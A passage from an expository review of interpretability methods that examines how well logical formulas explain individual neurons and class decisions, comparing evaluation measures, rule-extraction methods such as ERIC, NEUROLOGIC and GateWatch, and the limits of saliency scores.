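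Two other measures use counts of whole photographs, and a third uses altered photographs. The table gives the average of each measure for the ResNet-18, first for Network Dissection's single labels and then for formulas of up to three concepts, both based on the top 0.5% of activations.

| Measure | Definition | What a low value indicates | Single label | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | Shared locations divided by combined locations | A poor fit of either kind | 0.05 | 0.08 |
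| Detection accuracy | Share of the formula's locations where the neuron is active | The formula is too broad | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Activation coverage | Share of the neuron's active locations where the formula is true | The formula omits much of the activity | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Sample coverage | Of the photographs that satisfy the formula somewhere, the share with an active location there | The neuron often misses the concept | 0.58 | 0.53 |
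| Explanation coverage | Of the photographs that activate the neuron, the share where the formula is true at an active location | The neuron is often active for other things | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Label masking | Similarity between the neuron's activations before and after hiding everything outside the formula's regions | The neuron depends on the surroundings | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Explanation coverage is low. On average, in 86% of the photographs that activate a neuron, the formula is false at every active location, so it does not explain why the neuron is active in those photographs.

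It is also odd that IoU rises by more than half while detection accuracy and activation coverage hardly change. The likely reason is that IoU punishes an imbalance between the two. For any one neuron,

1/IoU = 1/(detection accuracy) + 1/(activation coverage) − 1

A label with a detection accuracy of 0.30 and an activation coverage of 0.05 has an IoU of 0.045. If both are 0.175, their average is the same but the IoU is 0.096. Some of the improvement in IoU may therefore come from replacing labels that were far too broad or far too narrow with formulas of a more suitable size. Both measures vary less between neurons for formulas than for single labels, which fits this explanation.

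Label masking comes closest to testing the fourth assumption, since it removes the surroundings and measures how the neuron's activations change. If hiding the sky leaves the activations over a plane unchanged, the neuron doesn't depend on the sky. With a scene label, though, there is nothing to hide, so the similarity is perfect whether or not the label is right. La Rosa and colleagues note that most of Network Dissection's labels are scenes, which could explain why single labels score higher here. The measure also uses cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of the activations but ignores their overall strength, so a neuron whose activations all fell by half would still score 1.

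None of these measures is safe to use alone. When La Rosa searched each of the five ranges for the formulas with the highest detection accuracy, that accuracy rose from an average of 0.20 to 0.68, but IoU and activation coverage both fell to 0.01. Searching for the highest activation coverage instead produced the default labels made of common colours, because a formula that is true almost everywhere misses little of any neuron's activity.

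### Checking the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which measures can be trusted. They wrote 19 existing evaluation methods in a common form that compares a list of a neuron's activations with a list of where the concept is present. This let them test 18 measures on the same neurons.

An example from their paper shows the problem. Of six photographs of animals, a neuron is active only for the three that show a dog or a cat, so "pet" describes it perfectly. But "animal" also has an activation coverage of 1, since every photograph that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" also has a detection accuracy of 1, since every photograph of a dog activates the neuron. Only IoU gives all three labels different scores, with 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

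Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests for measures that score how well a concept describes a neuron. The missing-labels test starts from a concept that describes the neuron well and deletes a random half of its labels, as if the concept were too specific. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until about twice as many are labeled, as if the concept were too general. A good measure should give a lower score after either change. A measure passed a test if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. The researchers ran the tests on real neurons in vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched their concepts exactly.

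The table shows how often each measure's score fell for real neurons. The last column shows how reliably each measure ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. These results come from a different experiment, which used neurons whose correct concept is known, many of them in the output layer.

| Measure | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Ranking of known concepts |
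|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Detection accuracy | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| INVERT's AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Share of inputs where neuron and concept agree | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |

(Oikarinen and colleagues call detection accuracy "precision", activation coverage "recall" and INVERT's measure "inverse AUC".)

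Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC. The F1-score, which combines detection accuracy and activation coverage, always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how accuracy and coverage trade off as the threshold changes.

Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. If a concept is true of one input in a thousand, even large errors in its labels affect few inputs, and a measure that averages over all inputs hardly changes. For INVERT, the result means that AUC favours concepts that are too specific, so INVERT needs its minimum concept fraction.

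IoU's success in the extra-labels test is consistent with the argument about long formulas, because the test adds labels at random, and random locations lower even an IoU of 0.059. The beam search instead adds the best of thousands of concepts, which raises that IoU if it adds more than about one right location for every 17 wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions.

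In the ranking experiment, correlation, which uses the full range of activations, did better than IoU, which needs a threshold to turn activations into a mask. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that thresholding discards useful information and that no single threshold suits every neuron. The evidence is weaker for hidden neurons, which may have no single correct concept.

### Well-explained neurons and correct answers

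Mu and Andreas tested whether the IoU of a neuron's formula was related to the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated that neuron.

The scene classifier was somewhat more accurate when a neuron whose formula had a high IoU was active (r = 0.31 for formulas of up to ten concepts), and the correlation grew as the formulas became longer. The language network was less accurate when such a neuron was active (r = −0.60 for formulas of up to three concepts), and the negative correlation was stronger for shorter formulas. Squaring these values shows that IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between neurons in the scene classifier and 36% in the language network.

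Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the concepts. Broden's labels name things that are relevant to recognising scenes. The language concepts are mostly single words, and no simple rule about words can determine whether one sentence entails another, so a neuron that such a rule describes well has probably learned a shortcut. On this view, whether a high IoU is a good sign depends on the concepts used in the formulas.

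Both results have other possible explanations. Some scenes may be easy to recognise and also full of objects that Broden labels well, in which case the neurons active for them would have high scores without contributing more to the answer. In the language network, a neuron that is active for most sentence pairs can get a high IoU from a formula that is true of nearly all pairs. The network's accuracy on the pairs that activate this neuron will be close to its overall accuracy, but its accuracy can be much higher on the pairs that activate a neuron active less often. Mu and Andreas don't report a comparison among neurons that are active equally often, so it is unclear how much of the negative correlation is due to differences in how often neurons are active.

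A correlation across neurons also can't confirm any particular formula. One reviewer noted that a weak correlation with accuracy might mean that individual neurons matter little, or that the method had failed to find good explanations for them.

### Copy-paste edits

Mu and Andreas's most direct evidence comes from editing inputs. The neurons they studied connect directly to the classes, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how much the neuron's activation raises that class's score. They picked neurons with large weights whose formulas suggested a mistake the network might make, then edited an input by hand to try to cause that mistake.

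A neuron that detects non-blue water is one of the main contributors to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another neuron contributes to "clean room", a dust-free room used in laboratories, and also detects ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

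For the language network, Mu and Andreas started with the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", which the network correctly classified as entailment. To exploit neuron 39, the "nobody" detector, they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The network then predicted "contradiction", although they judge the correct label to be "neutral". Adding "near a couch" to another hypothesis had the same effect through neuron 133, which responds to words related to couches.

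In the two other language examples, the edit changes the correct answer but not the network's. In one, the premise describes a woman holding golf balls while reaching into a hole, and the hypothesis is that she is sitting down. Once the edit removes the part about reaching, she might be sitting, but the network still answers "contradiction". Neuron 15, which detects "sitting" in the hypothesis, would produce this result, but so would a network that ignored the deleted words.

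A reviewer complained that this part of the paper offered tantalising examples but "no large-scale measurements, tables, or graphs", so it was unclear what to make of them. Another asked how much the results depended on the position and size of the pasted object. Mu and Andreas added an appendix in which they varied both. If the object was too small, the prediction didn't change. Otherwise the igloo edit worked quite reliably, but an edit meant to turn a street into a fire escape was less reliable. They didn't report how many edits they had tried or how often edits guided by formulas succeeded compared with other edits of the same size.

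A successful edit doesn't show that the chosen neuron caused the new prediction. The igloo edit changes the activations of many neurons at once, and any of them could be responsible. Some of the edits also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, even though those networks don't contain the neurons that inspired them. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that all four networks learned the same biases from their training data, which is plausible. The igloo edit didn't transfer, so they regard that mistake as specific to the ResNet-18.

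A stronger test would paste in the igloo while holding the neuron's activation at its original value. If the prediction then stayed at "corridor", the edit's effect would depend on the neuron. If the prediction still changed to "clean room", other neurons would be enough to produce the effect.

Mu and Andreas warn against treating the explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, particularly where the stakes are high. They say such explanations can't establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions.

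### Removing and steering neurons

A causal test can examine how concepts in the input affect the neuron or how the neuron affects the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes two ways to test the neuron's effect on the output. Ablation sets an activation to zero. If a behaviour then disappears, the activation was probably necessary for it on the inputs tested. Steering adds to an activation. If the behaviour then appears, the activation can be sufficient for it in that context. However, steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the activation, so it doesn't show how the behaviour usually arises.

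No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed or steered neurons chosen by their logical formulas. La Rosa and colleagues removed activation ranges, but this didn't test the formulas, because it would have changed the same 12.9% of predictions whatever formulas the neurons had. Recent work with single concepts shows what a proper test might involve.

- *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes adding a constant to the activation of one neuron at every position in a text. When the neuron was one associated with the concept "work", a story that began "Once upon a time" contained noticeably more about work.
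- *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses removal to test whether a certain range of a neuron's activations belongs to a concept. If it does, removing the range should harm performance on that concept and leave performance on others mostly intact. The second condition is important, since removing a neuron entirely can damage many abilities at once.

By the same reasoning, if "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes neuron 483, removing the neuron should change the network's answers mainly for photographs of water that isn't blue. If removing it changed answers just as often for photographs without water, the formula would be a poor description of what the neuron contributes.

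Formulas containing NOT show especially clearly why the link from input to neuron needs its own test. "AND NOT blue" could mean that blue suppresses the neuron, or only that blue water fails to activate it, and the masks would look the same in both cases. To examine neurons that respond to the absence of a concept, *What is Missing?* (2026) adds the concept to images that lack it. On an artificial dataset, the average activation fell from 0.22 to −0.11. On ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, it fell from −0.06 to −0.73 with a controlled edit and to −0.98 with a pasted patch. The edits only approximate an ideal intervention, which would change only the concept, but both kinds lowered the activation, so the effect is less likely to come from the way the images were altered. The same procedure could show whether adding blue to a photograph of a brown river suppresses neuron 483.

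### Whether people can use the formulas

Even a correct formula is useful only if its readers can understand it, and few studies of compositional explanations have involved users.

The ratings in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* came from people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. La Rosa and Gilpin admitted only people with proven skills in evaluating and training AI systems, and discarded three responses completed in under ten minutes. The 60 neurons were the first ones in each network, not hand-picked, and the formulas described their highest range of activation. Even with these skilled participants, La Rosa and Gilpin name two current limitations, which are that logical formulas are complex and that readers need to understand the network's task.

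*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which reports a large crowdsourced comparison of methods for explaining neurons in vision models, describes the same trade-off. Formulas such as "dog OR cat" are typically more accurate than single labels but harder to understand. They also take more work to evaluate, because someone has to label every concept they contain.

Asking people whether a concept is visible in the active area or relevant to the task measures whether a formula seems reasonable to them. A more demanding study would give people a formula and new photographs, and count how often they correctly predicted where the neuron was active. It could compare long formulas with single labels and with no explanation. No such study of compositional explanations appears to exist, so it is unknown whether a ten-concept formula helps a reader more than its first three concepts do.

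## Extracting logical rules for a class decision

A class decision depends on many neurons together, so formulas for single neurons can't explain it. A rule for a class such as "street" is easier to check than a neuron's formula, because the network gives a definite answer for every photograph and we can count how often the rule gives the same one (its fidelity). It is difficult to decide whether the rule's conditions should refer to input features or to internal neurons.

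### Rules from outside and inside the network

Andrews and colleagues named three ways of extracting rules, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues still use their terms. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and looks for rules that predict its answers from its inputs. Craven and Shavlik's decision tree, built only by querying the network, is an example. A decompositional method finds rules for individual hidden and output neurons and then combines them, as in Craven's example, where rules about the inputs replace three hidden neurons. An eclectic method also examines the hidden neurons, but produces rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

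Pedagogical methods work with any classifier but don't show its internal steps. Decompositional methods follow those steps, but the combined rules can become very large. Suppose the rule for a class joins three neurons with AND, and each neuron has a rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of four ANDs with three conditions each. Substituting these rules and expanding the result into DNF gives 4³ = 64 ANDs of nine conditions. If those conditions are also neurons with rules of this size, the next substitution gives 4¹² ANDs, or about 17 million, before any simplification.

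Several recent methods avoid this growth by stopping after one step. Their rules link the neurons of a single late layer to the classes, and people or programs then name the neurons.

### M-of-N rules

A neuron adds up weighted inputs, so many different combinations can activate it, and a DNF has to list them all. An M-of-N rule is often shorter. It is true when at least M of its N conditions are true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, give the example "2 of {X1, X2, NOT X3}", which means the same as

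(X1 AND X2) OR (X1 AND NOT X3) OR (X2 AND NOT X3)

The tiny network from Craven's thesis fits this form well. Its inputs have weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it answers "yes" when their sum exceeds 9. The DNF given earlier for this network has nine conditions. An equivalent rule has four:

x1 AND 2 of {x2, x3, NOT x5}

Without x1, the sum can reach at most 8, so x1 is necessary. The weights of x2, x3 and x5 are equal in size, so only the number of favourable inputs among them matters. An M-of-N rule is in effect a neuron whose weights all have the same size, so for many neurons with unequal weights it is only an approximation.

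Odense and d'Avila Garcez searched for M-of-N rules by sorting a neuron's inputs by the size of their weights and negating those with negative weights. For each N, they took the first N inputs and tried every M. They scored each rule by its disagreement with the network plus a penalty for complexity, which they measured by the length of the equivalent DNF. The rule "5 of 13" counts as very complex because its DNF contains 1,287 ANDs of five conditions each.

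With a mild penalty, rules for the final layer agreed with the network 98.7% of the time on handwritten digits, 98.8% on pictures of clothing and 99.9% on photographs of faces. These figures seem to be averages over a separate yes-or-no question for each class. The results are good but less impressive than they first appear, because with ten digits, a rule that always output "no" would already agree about 90% of the time.

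Hidden layers were much harder to describe with rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both short and accurate, and in some layers even complex rules left substantial errors. They suggest that many inputs each have too little effect to appear in a rule but have a large effect together. Errors would build up from one layer to the next in a full chain of rules, but they could not in these tests, because each layer's inputs were the network's real activations.

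### ERIC

The final layer is therefore the most promising place for rules. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, extracted rules that link a late convolutional layer to the network's answers. Their method has four steps:

1. It makes each neuron true or false. For every photograph, it adds up the absolute values in the neuron's activation map and counts the neuron as active if the total is above its average over the training photographs.
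2. It trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the active and inactive neurons. Each path through the tree becomes a rule that joins the tests along the path with AND.
3. It simplifies the rules. If "A AND B" and "A AND NOT B" both lead to "street", for example, it keeps only A.
4. A person names each neuron in the rules after looking at the ten training photographs that activate it most strongly.

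Townsend and colleagues applied the method to VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They used five kinds of road scene from Places365 and trained a separate network for each of the ten possible sets of three. The best rules came from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons. For the set containing desert roads, forest roads and streets, 25 rules with a total of 127 conditions used only 33 distinct variables. The rules classified 90.3% of test photographs correctly, compared with 94.7% for the network.

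Across the ten sets, the rules were on average about 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks, with gaps ranging from 0.1 to 21.3 points. A large gap limits fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network. For driveways, forest roads and streets, the network classified 90.9% of photographs correctly and the rules 69.6%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 21.3% of photographs, so fidelity was at most 78.7%.

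Townsend and colleagues also extracted rules from several layers at once. As they added layers, accuracy fell and the number of conditions grew exponentially, much as in the substitution example above.

#### Reading the rules

Once the neurons are named, one rule is "crowd AND NOT grass", which leads to "street". Another leads to "desert road" when the grass neuron is active and three tree neurons are not. Neither would work as a general definition, since many fields, for example, have grass and no trees. Townsend and colleagues point out that the rules only have to separate the network's three classes.

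The rules can also help to explain mistakes. The network and the rule about grass without trees both classified one forest road as a desert road. Townsend and colleagues suggest that the photograph had too few trees to activate the tree neurons. The network and the rules also both mistook a forest-class photograph with people and no grass for a street. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the rules reproduce the network's mistakes.

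The decision tree uses neurons that predict the network's answer, but the network doesn't necessarily rely on them. If two neurons are nearly always active together, the tree may pick one even if the later layers use only the other. Removing the neurons named in a rule and checking whether the answer changes would test whether the network relies on them.

### NeSyFOLD and rules with exceptions

NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar and colleagues (2024), also turns each neuron of an image classifier into a true-or-false value, learns rules from these values and names the neurons afterwards. According to Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, NeSyFOLD builds on FOLD-SE, a program that learns logical rules from tables. FOLD-SE uses sequential covering, finding a rule for some of the examples, setting those examples aside and looking for another rule for the rest.

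The rules consist of defaults and exceptions. An invented rule set for "bathroom" might be:

- The photograph shows a bathroom if neuron 12 is active, unless exception 1 applies.
- Exception 1 applies if neuron 40 is active and neuron 7 is not.

The equivalent DNF is "(neuron 12 AND NOT neuron 40) OR (neuron 12 AND neuron 7)". This DNF is as easy to read as the default form, but exceptions can have exceptions of their own, and a DNF that spells out every combination is then much longer. The default form also puts the usual case first, as people often do when they explain things.

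Delvecchio and colleagues criticise NeSyFOLD for not giving semantic names to the exceptions. In the example, a reader might learn that neuron 12 responds to sinks but would have to work out the meaning of "exception 1" from neurons 40 and 7. They also see its dependence on convolutional networks as a limitation, because transformers now outperform these networks.

Another way to make such rules easier to read is to change how the network is trained. Elite BackProp trains the network to tie each class to a small group of neurons that are rarely active but respond strongly to that class. A rule learner then has fewer useful neurons to choose from, so it can produce fewer and shorter rules. But this is a form of trained-in logic, so the rules can't explain a network trained without it.

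### NEUROLOGIC

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The main example is DistilBERT, a six-layer model with about 66 million parameters, trained to classify tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. The method can build rules from the neurons of any single layer without first finding rules for earlier layers.

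#### Choosing neurons and thresholds

ERIC gives each neuron one threshold, its average total. NEUROLOGIC instead looks for the threshold that best separates one class from the others. It scores a threshold t by its purity:

purity(t) = (share of inputs in the class with activation ≥ t) + (share of other inputs with activation < t)

Suppose a neuron is above the threshold for 40 of 50 sad tweets and below it for 150 of 200 other tweets. Its purity is the sum of these two shares, 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55. Perfect separation gives 2, and a threshold below every activation gives 1, because the first share is then 1 and the second is 0. The method finds the best threshold for every neuron and class, then keeps the neurons with the highest purity for each class. For the tweets, Geng and colleagues kept 15 neurons per class.

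#### From activation patterns to a DNF

Each input in a class now has a pattern that records which of the selected neurons are active. NEUROLOGIC turns every distinct pattern into an AND and joins these with OR. In an example with four neurons, five inputs have three distinct patterns: all four neurons active, all but the fourth, and all but the third. The resulting DNF is

(p1 AND p2 AND p3 AND p4) OR (p1 AND p2 AND p3 AND NOT p4) OR (p1 AND p2 AND NOT p3 AND p4)

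This is equivalent to "p1 AND p2 AND (p3 OR p4)", so some of the length is easy to remove.

The bigger problem is that such a DNF may only record the inputs it came from. It is true of all of them by construction, so fitting them is no evidence that it captures anything general. Fifteen neurons have 32,768 possible patterns, and the data contains only about 5,000 tweets. A new sad tweet would satisfy none of the ANDs if its pattern differed from every recorded pattern by even one neuron. Odense and d'Avila Garcez make the same objection to adding one rule for each observed pattern, which they say turns the network into a large lookup table. The same pattern can also occur in two classes, which makes the rules for both true.

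NEUROLOGIC therefore uses a decision tree to find a smaller set of conditions that separates the classes. If p1 and p2 are enough to identify a class, the tree can leave out p3 and p4, and the rule then also covers patterns that never occurred in the data. Unlike the algebraic simplification above, this step can change the rule's output, even on inputs that the original DNF covered.

#### Results on tables of data

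Geng and colleagues first tested the method on small networks and compared it with CGXplain, an earlier method. For these tests, they described each neuron in the last hidden layer with a decision tree over the input features. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Data | Fidelity, NEUROLOGIC | Fidelity, CGXplain | ANDs, NEUROLOGIC | ANDs, CGXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.8 | 3.6 |
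| Breast cancer, hormone receptors | 92.7% | 94.7% | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 92.0% | 89.1% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Gamma rays | 90.8% | 91.5% | 6.0 | 7.4 |

NEUROLOGIC was less faithful on three of the four datasets, but it was faster on all of them and its ANDs were shorter. On tumour type, for example, they averaged 2.7 conditions, compared with 27.8 for CGXplain. These counts may not include the trees that describe NEUROLOGIC's neurons, in which case its rules are longer than they appear.

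NEUROLOGIC's best result, a fidelity of 92.0% on the tumour-type data, is also its least informative. Only 8.7% of the patients have the rarer type, so always predicting the common type would be right 91.3% of the time. NEUROLOGIC's rules were right 90.7% of the time. The high fidelity could therefore mean little more than that both the network and the rules usually predict the common type.

#### Results on tweets

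On the tweets, accuracy rose from about 39% for rules from the first layer to 80.58% for rules from the sixth, close to the network's 80.59%. This similarity in accuracy does not establish high fidelity. The network and the rules were each wrong on about 19.4% of tweets, so fidelity could be anywhere from about 61%, if they were wrong on entirely different tweets, to almost 100%, if they gave the same wrong answers on the same tweets. Geng and colleagues report fidelity for the small networks but not for the transformer.

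The sixth-layer rules consist of 114 ANDs with about 540 conditions, which is still a lot to read. Geng and colleagues find that the best AND for each class accounts for much of the rules' accuracy, and the others cover less typical tweets. The selected neurons in that layer have an average purity of about 1.8, so some neurons nearly identify a class by themselves. Most of the classification has already happened by this layer, and the rules describe only the last step.

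The conditions rarely contain NOT, which Geng and colleagues take as a sign that neurons detect particular patterns rather than suppress irrelevant ones. However, a neuron has high purity only if its activations are higher for the class than for the others, so selecting neurons by purity favours conditions without NOT. For example, a neuron that is reliably inactive for sad tweets would have low purity for sadness and would not be selected for that class.

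#### Connecting the neurons to words

To find out what the neurons respond to, Geng and colleagues masked one word at a time. If masking a word turned off a neuron that had to be active for a rule to apply, they linked the word and its position, such as "at the end of the sentence", to the rule. Masking gives stronger evidence than a list of tweets that activate the neuron, because it tests whether the word affects the neuron.

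For sadness, the links in the first two layers are mostly to common words such as "the" and "I", while those in the last two are mainly to words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". The pattern is less clear for other classes. For example, the leading words for optimism in the sixth layer are "not", "s" and "user".

Geng and colleagues also compared their words for sadness with a published dictionary of emotional words. Their words achieved an F1-score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for the dictionary. The rules had 80.58% accuracy over four classes when they used neurons, so they seem to lose much of their predictive power when words replace the neurons. The size of the loss is uncertain because accuracy and F1-score are different measures.

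### From a trained classifier to a Boolean circuit

The methods so far use single neurons, but a rule can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate model trained to reconstruct a network's activations from a few active features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations and is often easier for people to describe than a neuron. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) combines such features from the language model Gemma-2-9B into small logical rules.

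One of their techniques, called Compile, starts with a trained logistic classifier. For each text, this classifier sums a constant and the weights of the active features, and outputs "yes" if the result is at least zero. Compile scales the weights and constant, rounds them to integers, and uses chip-design software to convert the calculation into a Boolean circuit, a network of gates such as AND, OR and NOT.

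Suppose the rounded weights of three features are 2, 2 and −2, and the constant is −1. The classifier answers "yes" exactly when

(b1 AND b2) OR (b1 AND NOT b3) OR (b2 AND NOT b3)

is true. This is the rule "2 of {b1, b2, NOT b3}", so M-of-N rules appear again when the weights have equal size. The circuit and the rounded classifier agree for every possible combination of features, which no fidelity measured on a sample can guarantee.

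Exact circuits are usually too large to read. Those built from features of a single layer had 6,157 gates on average. Compile shortens a circuit by replacing the output of a gate with "true", "false" or one of the gate's inputs, using the replacements that reduce accuracy on validation data the least. Removing one gate can make others redundant, and in one example a single replacement reduced seven gates to one. Circuits with at most five gates were right on 78.5% of test texts on average across 24 tasks.

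The pruned circuit can disagree with the original classifier because Compile scores replacements against the task's correct labels, not the classifier's answers. Even the exact circuit explains only the decisions of the added classifier, which learned from labelled texts to recognise something like clickbait in Gemma's activations. It doesn't show whether Gemma itself uses the same features for anything.

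### Rules evolved to match a network

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses a pedagogical method, so its rules contain only input features. For a medical classifier, the method started with 100 rule sets and combined and altered them over 200 generations, favouring those that gave the same answers as the network. Each condition in a rule compares a feature with a number or with another feature, and the rule set gives a default answer when no rule applies.

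In a second version, selection also favoured rule sets with fewer conditions. Kodavanti and colleagues tested both versions on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on records without extreme values, then tested it on other records with and without extreme values.

Their results give accuracy against the true diagnoses, not fidelity. In one breast cancer test, the two are the same because the network was right on every record without extreme values. The evolved rules were right on 94.7% of these records, so their fidelity was also 94.7%. Asking for short rules reduced the average number of conditions from 38.6 to 1.5 without changing their fidelity in this test.

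On the records with extreme values, the network was right on 75.9% and the short rules on 92.5%, so the two disagreed on at least 16.6% of these records. Kodavanti and colleagues treat the rules' higher accuracy as an advantage, but a doctor who used the rules to check the network would get no warning that it fails on unusual patients.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the rules have to match. When the original data was unavailable, Kodavanti and colleagues generated random records within the range of each feature and labeled them with the network's outputs. In the breast cancer test where accuracy equals fidelity, both fell from 94.7% to 92.7%. They suggest that the rules were fitted more to regions with few real patients, where the network had learned little.

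### What the rules are fitted to

These methods have different targets, and the target determines what their rules can explain.

| Method | What the conditions refer to | What the rules are fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| M-of-N search (Odense and d'Avila Garcez) | Neurons in the previous layer | The network's own activations |
| ERIC | Neurons in a late layer | The network's answers |
| NEUROLOGIC | Neurons in a chosen layer | Apparently the labels in the data |
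| Compile in GateWatch | Sparse autoencoder features | Labels, through a separate classifier |
| NeuroRule | Input features | The network's answers |

For NEUROLOGIC, Geng and colleagues group inputs by the class they belong to, and their sample code takes class labels along with the activations. They don't mention replacing these labels with the network's predictions.

The choice between fitting rules to the labels and fitting them to the network's answers matters most where the network is wrong. Suppose a network classifies sarcastic angry tweets as joyful, but its neurons still contain enough information to recognise sarcasm. Rules fitted to the labels could classify these tweets as angry and so hide the mistake, whereas rules fitted to the network's answers would have to reproduce it. It would be useful to measure fidelity separately on the inputs the network gets wrong, because overall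 fidelity can be high even if the rules fail to reproduce most of the mistakes.

### When the rule is right and the names are wrong

A rule over internal neurons can match the network closely and still mislead readers if the neurons are misnamed. Fidelity compares the network's answers with those the rule gives using the neurons' actual activations. Swapping the names "crowd" and "grass" in ERIC's rule for streets would change what the rule means to a reader without changing its fidelity.

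Names can be wrong because, among other reasons, some neurons are polysemantic. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute this to networks representing more features than they have neurons. Sparse autoencoder features reduce the problem but don't remove it. Spanioli and David note that the machine-written descriptions of their features are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong, so readers may misinterpret even an exact rule.

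Another weakness of ERIC's naming step is that the names come from the ten photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, but the rules count the neuron as active whenever its total is above average. The neuron for crowds could therefore be active for many photographs that don't resemble those ten. "NOT grass" means that the grass neuron's total is no higher than average, so the photograph may still contain some grass. Townsend and colleagues also found some neurons hard to name. They called one "grey" because some of its photographs had large grey areas, and used "TreesMisc" as a placeholder name for another whose photographs had no obvious common feature.

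An invented example shows how errors in a rule combine with errors in its neurons' names. Suppose neuron 334 is named "crowd" and neuron 12 is named "grass", and the rule "neuron 334 AND NOT neuron 12" matches the network's answer to "Is this a street?" on 95 of 100 photographs. A reader who sees only the names looks for a crowd and no grass, and reaches the same answer as the neuron rule on 80 photographs. Because there are only two possible answers, the reader agrees with the network on any photograph where both the reader and the network disagree with the rule. If all 5 of the rule's errors fall among the 20 photographs where the reader disagrees with the rule, the reader disagrees with the network on 20 − 5 = 15. If none do, the reader disagrees with the network on 20 + 5 = 25. The named rule's fidelity is therefore between 75% and 85%, although the reported figure would be 95%.

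Longer rules have more names that can be wrong. If each name is correct for 90% of photographs and the errors are independent, all the names in a rule with five conditions are correct for only about 59% of photographs. Some errors don't change the rule's answer, because an AND with one false condition is false whatever the other conditions are. Even so, a few imperfect names can matter more than a small error in the rule.

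Measuring the combined error directly would be simple but laborious. People would record which named concepts appear in new photographs, apply the rule using only those records, and compare the result with the network's answers. Townsend and colleagues did not do this for ERIC. Geng and colleagues came closer in their comparison of sadness words by scoring words instead of neurons, but they compared the words with the labels in the data, not with the network's answers.

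## Logical explanations in terms of input features

The methods in this section explain one prediction at a time using conditions on input features, which avoids the problem of naming neurons. Some also prove that the explanation is correct, which mostly can't be done with the class rules in the previous section.

A small classifier with three true-or-false features will serve as the example:

f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3)

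It answers "yes" (1) for the inputs (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), and "no" (0) for the other five.

### What importance scores leave out

Saliency methods, which produce heat maps, score each input feature by its importance to the prediction. But one score per feature doesn't show how the features combine.

Shapley values, a common kind of score, illustrate this. Every feature starts at 0, the features switch to their actual values one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in output it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For f at (1,1,1), x1 receives the credit when x2 or x3 comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders. The features x2 and x3 each receive it in one order, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

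Now consider a different classifier:

g = x1 OR (x2 AND x3)

For g, x1 again gets the credit in four of the six orders, all except the two where x2 and x3 both come before it, and x2 and x3 get it in one order each. The scores at (1,1,1) are therefore the same for both functions, even though x1 is necessary but not sufficient for a "yes" in f, and sufficient but not necessary in g.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, looked for failures of this kind in trained networks. They built nine datasets in which a formula determines the correct class. One of them has eight true-or-false inputs, and the label is "yes" when

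(a1 AND a2) AND (b1 OR b2) AND (c1 XOR c2)

is true. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The remaining two inputs never affect the label, so a good method should score them below the inputs that settle the answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks and transformers on these datasets, and mainly analysed the 233 networks that classified every test input correctly.

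All 12 saliency methods tested sometimes scored an irrelevant input above one needed for the answer. In a second test, new networks were trained with the low-scoring inputs hidden. Some pairs of examples then looked identical in every relevant position, yet the new network put them in different classes, matching the original network's classification of both. The examples differed only in the irrelevant positions, so the pattern of hidden inputs must have carried information about the class. This was rare for some methods on simple datasets, but it happened consistently with every method on the hardest dataset, which had four possible values per input and XOR as the outer connective.

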